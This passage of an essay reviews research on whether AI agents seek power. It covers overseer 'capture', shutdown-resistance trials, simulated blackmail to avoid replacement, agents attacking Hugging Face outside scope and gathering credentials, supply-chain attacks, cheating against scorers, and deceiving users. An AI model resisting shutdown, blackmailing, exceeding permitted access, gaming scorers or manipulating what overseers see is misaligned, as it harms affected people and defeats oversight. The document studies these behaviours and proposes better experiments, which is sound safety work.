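The more original part of the paper is about whom a system would seek power over. Clark observes that only a few people can intervene, mainly operators, AI companies and regulators. A system whose goal requires humans to flourish has no reason to kill everyone, but it could still have a reason to manage those few. Intervention can become less likely because people see accurately what the system does and have no complaints, which Clark calls trust, or because the system has interfered with what they see or can do,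 which Clark calls capture. Clark argues that unless the goal includes people's control over the system, it may give the system no strong reason to prefer trust to capture.

This complicates Thorstad's comparison, in which greater power requires a more dramatic crime. A system that controlled what a few officials saw might take control away from everyone else without gathering many resources. Clark shows how a settled agent could have some incentive to do this, but not that the incentive would outweigh the risk of being caught.

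### Room to choose

Some people in the forum debates doubt that useful systems will have much opportunity to seek power. They point out that developers have built the most capable systems by training them with very detailed feedback, such as whether they predicted each word of a text correctly. Agents trained with few constraints and distant rewards often fail completely or learn something useless. On this view, developers who want capable systems will keep them tightly constrained anyway, and can use those systems to help make later ones safe.

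This is a good description of how language models learn to predict text, but it fits less well with the work people want agents to do. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) points out that people often cannot specify every step of a task in advance, especially when they are unsure what will happen. An agent is useful because they can give it a goal and some constraints and let it work out the means. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger who had to choose every lane for a driverless taxi might as well drive herself. The longer and less familiar a job is, the more of these choices people have to leave to the system.

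A useful system needs some freedom to choose how it does a job, but it can have that without being free to gain unlimited power. Suppose a job involves ten decisions with four options each, so there are about a million possible plans. A budget and a list of permitted accounts might rule out 99 per cent of them and still leave over 10,000. How safe these constraints were would depend on whether any of the remaining plans gained more power than the job needed, which we can't find out by counting them.

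Some jobs require enormous power. A system that ran a country's electricity grid would have power over millions of people without having sought it, because its operators would have granted it. Jenner's proposal to limit systems to the power their tasks require would do little to reduce that power. People would have to rely on tailcalled's alternative, a system that has the power to harm them but doesn't use it.

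## What experiments on AI systems show

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems take power that no one has given them when they could do so. In a typical test, a language model has the chance to do something its users would not want, such as block its own shutdown, hide a message or break into a computer, and the researchers count how often it does. Few of these tests involve gathering resources, so they bear on Bostrom's list only indirectly. But they can help show whether this behavior becomes more common as systems become more capable, whether clear instructions stop it, and whether it ever occurs when no task gives the system a reason for it.

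Premise 5 depends most on the last of these. Nearly all the tests give the system a task, and while the system is working on it, a task-bound tendency can look exactly like a persistent one.

### More capable systems

The largest study is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It covers 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated work settings. In one, an employee asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it. In another, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because the model may have an innocent reason for them.

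They varied twelve features of these settings independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect them to matter. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goal and the company's, and whether a person would review its actions. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, provided a comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues then estimated the effect of each feature with the model

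P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)).

Here b is the starting point for a particular AI model in a particular setting, and each c is the effect of the current value of one feature. Adding about 0.69 to their sum doubles the odds of an unsanctioned act, which raises a 1 per cent chance to about 2 per cent and a 33 per cent chance to about 50 per cent.

To measure how far strategic features explain the behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues compared how much each set of features improves the predictions. Suppose the six strategic features alone improve them by 60 points, the other six alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic features then add 60 points on their own and 50 when combined with the other six, so they get credit for the average, 55 points, or 55 per cent of the total improvement. For most of the 17 models with clear enough results, the figure was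 between 30 and 70 per cent. They also sorted the models into four groups by capability, mainly using METR's time horizons, and found no clear trend from the weakest group to the strongest, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

This is some evidence that greater competence doesn't by itself make misconduct more calculating. It doesn't show whether more capable models misbehave more often, because the study measures what changes a model's behaviour, not how bad that behaviour is to begin with. The models also differ in other ways, including who trained them and how often they notice they are being tested.

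The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict between their goal and the company's. The effect was especially large for three Claude 4.5 models in the setting with the chip email. They almost always did as the employee asked when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked for clarification and left the email unsent, although the matter was urgent. Hesitating over an odd request is far from seizing power, so this result is at most evidence of a task-bound use of skills. A useful control would let the model send the email and raise its doubts at the same time, to test whether it withheld the email only because it was asking for clarification.

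Comparing sizes of the same model removes some of the other differences between models. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, compared versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote responses to InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios about behavior such as evading shutdown, self-copying and avoiding monitoring. Another model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed such behavior. Hoscilowicz ended the scenarios with one of two short instructions, which either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or forbade behavior such as deception and resistance to shutdown.

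Model size had no consistent effect. With the forbidding instruction, the larger models did slightly better. Among the "Instruct" versions, which are trained to follow instructions, the share of bad responses was 2.82 per cent for the larger model and 4.23 per cent for the smaller one. That is a difference of about one response, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. Among the "Thinking" versions, which reason at greater length, the shares were 4.23 and 9.86 per cent. With the encouraging instruction, the larger Instruct version gave more bad responses than the smaller one, but the larger Thinking version gave fewer. These models are far less capable than the best ones of 2026, and a model that writes that it would avoid shutdown might not actually do so.

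Tests that involve hacking give a more worrying picture. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on.)

If AISI counted only completed attacks, some or all of this difference could come from skill, because a model that is better at attacks will complete more of them even if it tries no more often. AISI would have to count attempts separately from successes to show that Astra has a stronger tendency to attack. Even a real difference in tendency between models from one company would not establish that the tendency rises with capability, because the company probably trained them differently.

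The result fits either a task-bound tendency or a more persistent one. The attacks were task-bound if they were a way of finishing the assigned task. A good control would include some targets that clearly could not help with the task. Attacks by Astra on those targets as well would be evidence of a more persistent tendency.

OpenAI reports that Astra was *less* likely overall in its own evaluations to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Both findings could be true, since a model might respect most restrictions more reliably and still do worse in one kind of hacking exercise. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, OpenAI had to clarify which tests it had constructed after training. This matters because a model can pass a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere.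 OpenAI added that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points to less flattering findings in the same system card. It mentions independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval, and went ahead anyway.

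There is also some evidence from ordinary use. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes a study by CLTR, a British think tank, of more than 180,000 transcripts posted on X. CLTR found nearly 700 incidents in which AI systems deceived users or acted against their intentions, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. Companies released several more agentic models during those months, which may be part of the reason. However, if twice as many people had each given agents two and a half times as many jobs, incidents would have risen fivefold without any change in how the agents behaved. To rule this out, CLTR would need to know how many jobs agents did each month. Some incidents also have little to do with power. For example, an agent that deletes a company's database against instructions does a lot of damage but gains nothing it could use later.

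### When instructions set limits

Hoscilowicz's results suggest that instructions can matter far more than model size. The larger Instruct model gave bad responses 81.69 per cent of the time with the encouraging instruction and 2.82 per cent with the forbidding one. "Base" models, which are not trained to follow instructions, changed less. The larger one went from 60 per cent to about 25 per cent. Training a model to follow instructions therefore seems to make it easier to reduce or increase its apparent power-seeking by instruction.

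This is less reassuring than it looks, because the forbidding instruction mentions much of the conduct that the judge looks for, so the model needs little judgement to comply. The encouraging instruction more or less requests power-seeking, so 81.69 per cent is not a rate of *unrequested* power-seeking. The results fit either a persistent or a task-bound tendency, because a firm instruction could suppress both. A better comparison would add scenarios with no instruction about power, and others with only a general one, such as "do no more than the user has asked for".

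Järviniemi and colleagues also found that instructions had large effects. Telling models not to act in ways that people would disapprove of was among the most effective of their twelve changes, for both weaker and stronger models.

There has been more dispute about instructions to allow shutdown. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a series of simple questions. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next question would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

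How often the models resisted shutdown varied greatly from one model to another and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. The models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules, than when it was in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers added an instruction that allowing shutdown took priority over answering the questions, the model stopped resisting.

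Some people replied that the original instruction was clear enough. One compared it to telling somebody taking a maths quiz to hand over their pen if anyone comes for it. A person who then hid the pen could hardly claim to have misunderstood. This is a fair criticism of the word "ambiguity", but it does not show that the models were trying to survive. People on both sides have since agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not from a general tendency to preserve themselves.

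The shutdown results therefore fit a task-bound tendency well, although the added instruction could have overridden a persistent one. Triggering the shutdown after the last question would help distinguish the two, since the task would then give the model no reason to resist. Researchers could also train a goal into the model instead of stating it in the prompt. If the model still resisted shutdown when its instructions gave it nothing to finish, a badly worded prompt could not explain the resistance.

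*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts Palisade's results as evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes Palisade's finding from the claim that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist shutdown when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model that continues answering quiz questions gives us very little reason to believe this further claim.

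In July 2026, AI agents broke clear limits on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. Under the instructions, an agent could use only that flaw and would fail if it used another method. About 700 agents nevertheless took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not part of the assignment.

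METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been communicating this way for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

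One likely reason an instruction stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown but did not stop these agents is that Gemini could obey and still do everything it was told to do. ExploitGym's designers, by contrast, estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete through the specified flaw, so many agents that respected the limit were bound to fail. METR found that the agents that began to look for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. We should expect this if training rewards success but not honest reports of failure.

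Impossible tasks do not explain all of this behaviour. In another incident that summer, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by testing seven models on them over 122 runs. Some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI as explaining that the tasks were very hard and that mistakes in the set-up sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that there was no permitted solution. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

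Both incidents fit a task-bound tendency, because the forbidden acts were ways of getting the job done. A better-controlled experiment would randomly assign agents a solvable or unsolvable version of the same task and tell them truthfully which they had. If the tendency is task-bound, most of the misconduct should disappear when the permitted method is easy. Some might remain, because a forbidden shortcut could still be quicker.

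Anthropic has reported four incidents that are weaker evidence about limits. In each, a configuration mistake let Claude reach the open internet during a cybersecurity test, although its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed those instructions might treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise, so we can't infer that it would attack computers it believed were real. To find out, researchers could run the same test in a sealed simulation and vary whether the instructions describe the other computers as part of the exercise or as belonging to outsiders.

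### When no task calls for it

The Hugging Face attack seems a good place to look for a persistent tendency, since the agents gained access to so much. METR had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, and 89 wanted to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

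METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents involved used that same model. Nearly all the others used an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. We don't know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so we can't say which model was more likely to join.

Even if many of the labels are wrong, the agents showed a striking interest in the scoring. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no check on how answers were obtained, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in what they had. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems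 might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards. This suggests that the agents were pursuing a score and did not want control of Hugging Face for its own sake. AISI's tests also suggest that attempts to cheat for a score are common. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

It is harder to tell whether the agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials was task-bound or persistent. Such access could help an agent understand the scorer, but an agent with a persistent tendency would collect it even when the task didn't require it. By 13 July, some agents had administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR is not sure whether or how they used them. A researcher could simulate the situation with tasks that agents can easily complete by permitted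 means, and leave similar credentials within reach. Agents that seek access only to complete a task should ignore them.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. They ran experiments that might end their runs, or arranged for information about the scoring to reach other agents after they had finished. If agents had a general tendency towards self-preservation, we would expect the opposite. The behavior also doesn't fit a narrower tendency to preserve themselves for the sake of their task, since it didn't help the agent's own task.

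The sacrifice was often small, because many of these agents had already concluded that the scorer would disqualify them. One still had a very large computing budget, but reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which could explain their willingness to help. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, in which case they were still carrying out a task, though not one set by OpenAI.

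To test these explanations, investigators would need much more access to the models. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Removing the training in teamwork would be especially useful in this case. Reruns would also help with a bias in the evidence, because METR studied only agents that had used the main message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

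Threatening to replace a model is a more direct test of self-preservation. In a 2025 study, Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies and gave them harmless business goals. The models then faced either replacement by a newer version or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer committed harmful acts, including blackmail, in at least some cases when nothing else would prevent the replacement or achieve the goal.

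These results also fit either kind of tendency. A model might resist replacement because it tends to preserve itself whatever its job is, or because its replacement would leave the job undone. An experiment could distinguish these by comparing the model's response to a successor that would pursue the same goal with its response to one that would not. If the model resisted both equally, concern for the job could not be the reason.

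Anthropic's scenarios left the models very little choice, and the researchers adjusted them to bring out bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues explain why this makes the causes hard to identify. Suppose a researcher writes fifty versions of a story in which a company threatens to replace a model, and keeps the one that produces the most blackmail. Some of that blackmail will be due to chance, or to details that happen to work well alongside the threat. If the researcher removes the threat, blackmail will probably become less common even if the model has no general tendency to protect itself.

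Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned acts in the first versions of their settings, so they revised the settings until some appeared. To limit the bias this introduced, they tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, rather than on the combination most likely to produce such acts. This makes their comparisons fairer, but the settings are still unusual. The lack of unsanctioned acts in the first versions is also evidence that these models don't seek power at every opportunity.

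In the final versions, threats to the model had less consistent effects than its goals did. In 92 per cent of the cases where giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict over it, had a large effect, unsanctioned behaviour increased. This is easier to explain if the models are serving a stated goal than if they have a general tendency to protect themselves.

It also made little difference whether an unsanctioned act would work. An agent that hides a message only to avoid replacement has no reason to hide it if the replacement will go ahead anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models were responding more to striking features of the story than to consequences. They add that the models may not have noticed whether the act would work, because the settings often spent several paragraphs on threats and conflicts but treated this point more subtly. A follow-up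 could ask the models, in separate trials, whether the act would succeed, and compare only the settings in which they usually answer correctly.

Searches of existing records can show how often detectable kinds of serious misconduct occur. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched a very large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because it started from signs of internet access, it could have missed a model that kept extra storage for itself on an offline machine.

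None of these experiments and incidents shows what an agent does with spare resources once it has no more work. A researcher could tell an agent that its job is complete and scored, leave some unused computing time within its reach, and let it run for another hour. If it took the computing time, the researcher should repeat the trial after telling the agent that it will never get another job. An agent that was only preparing for its next assignment should leave the computing time alone.
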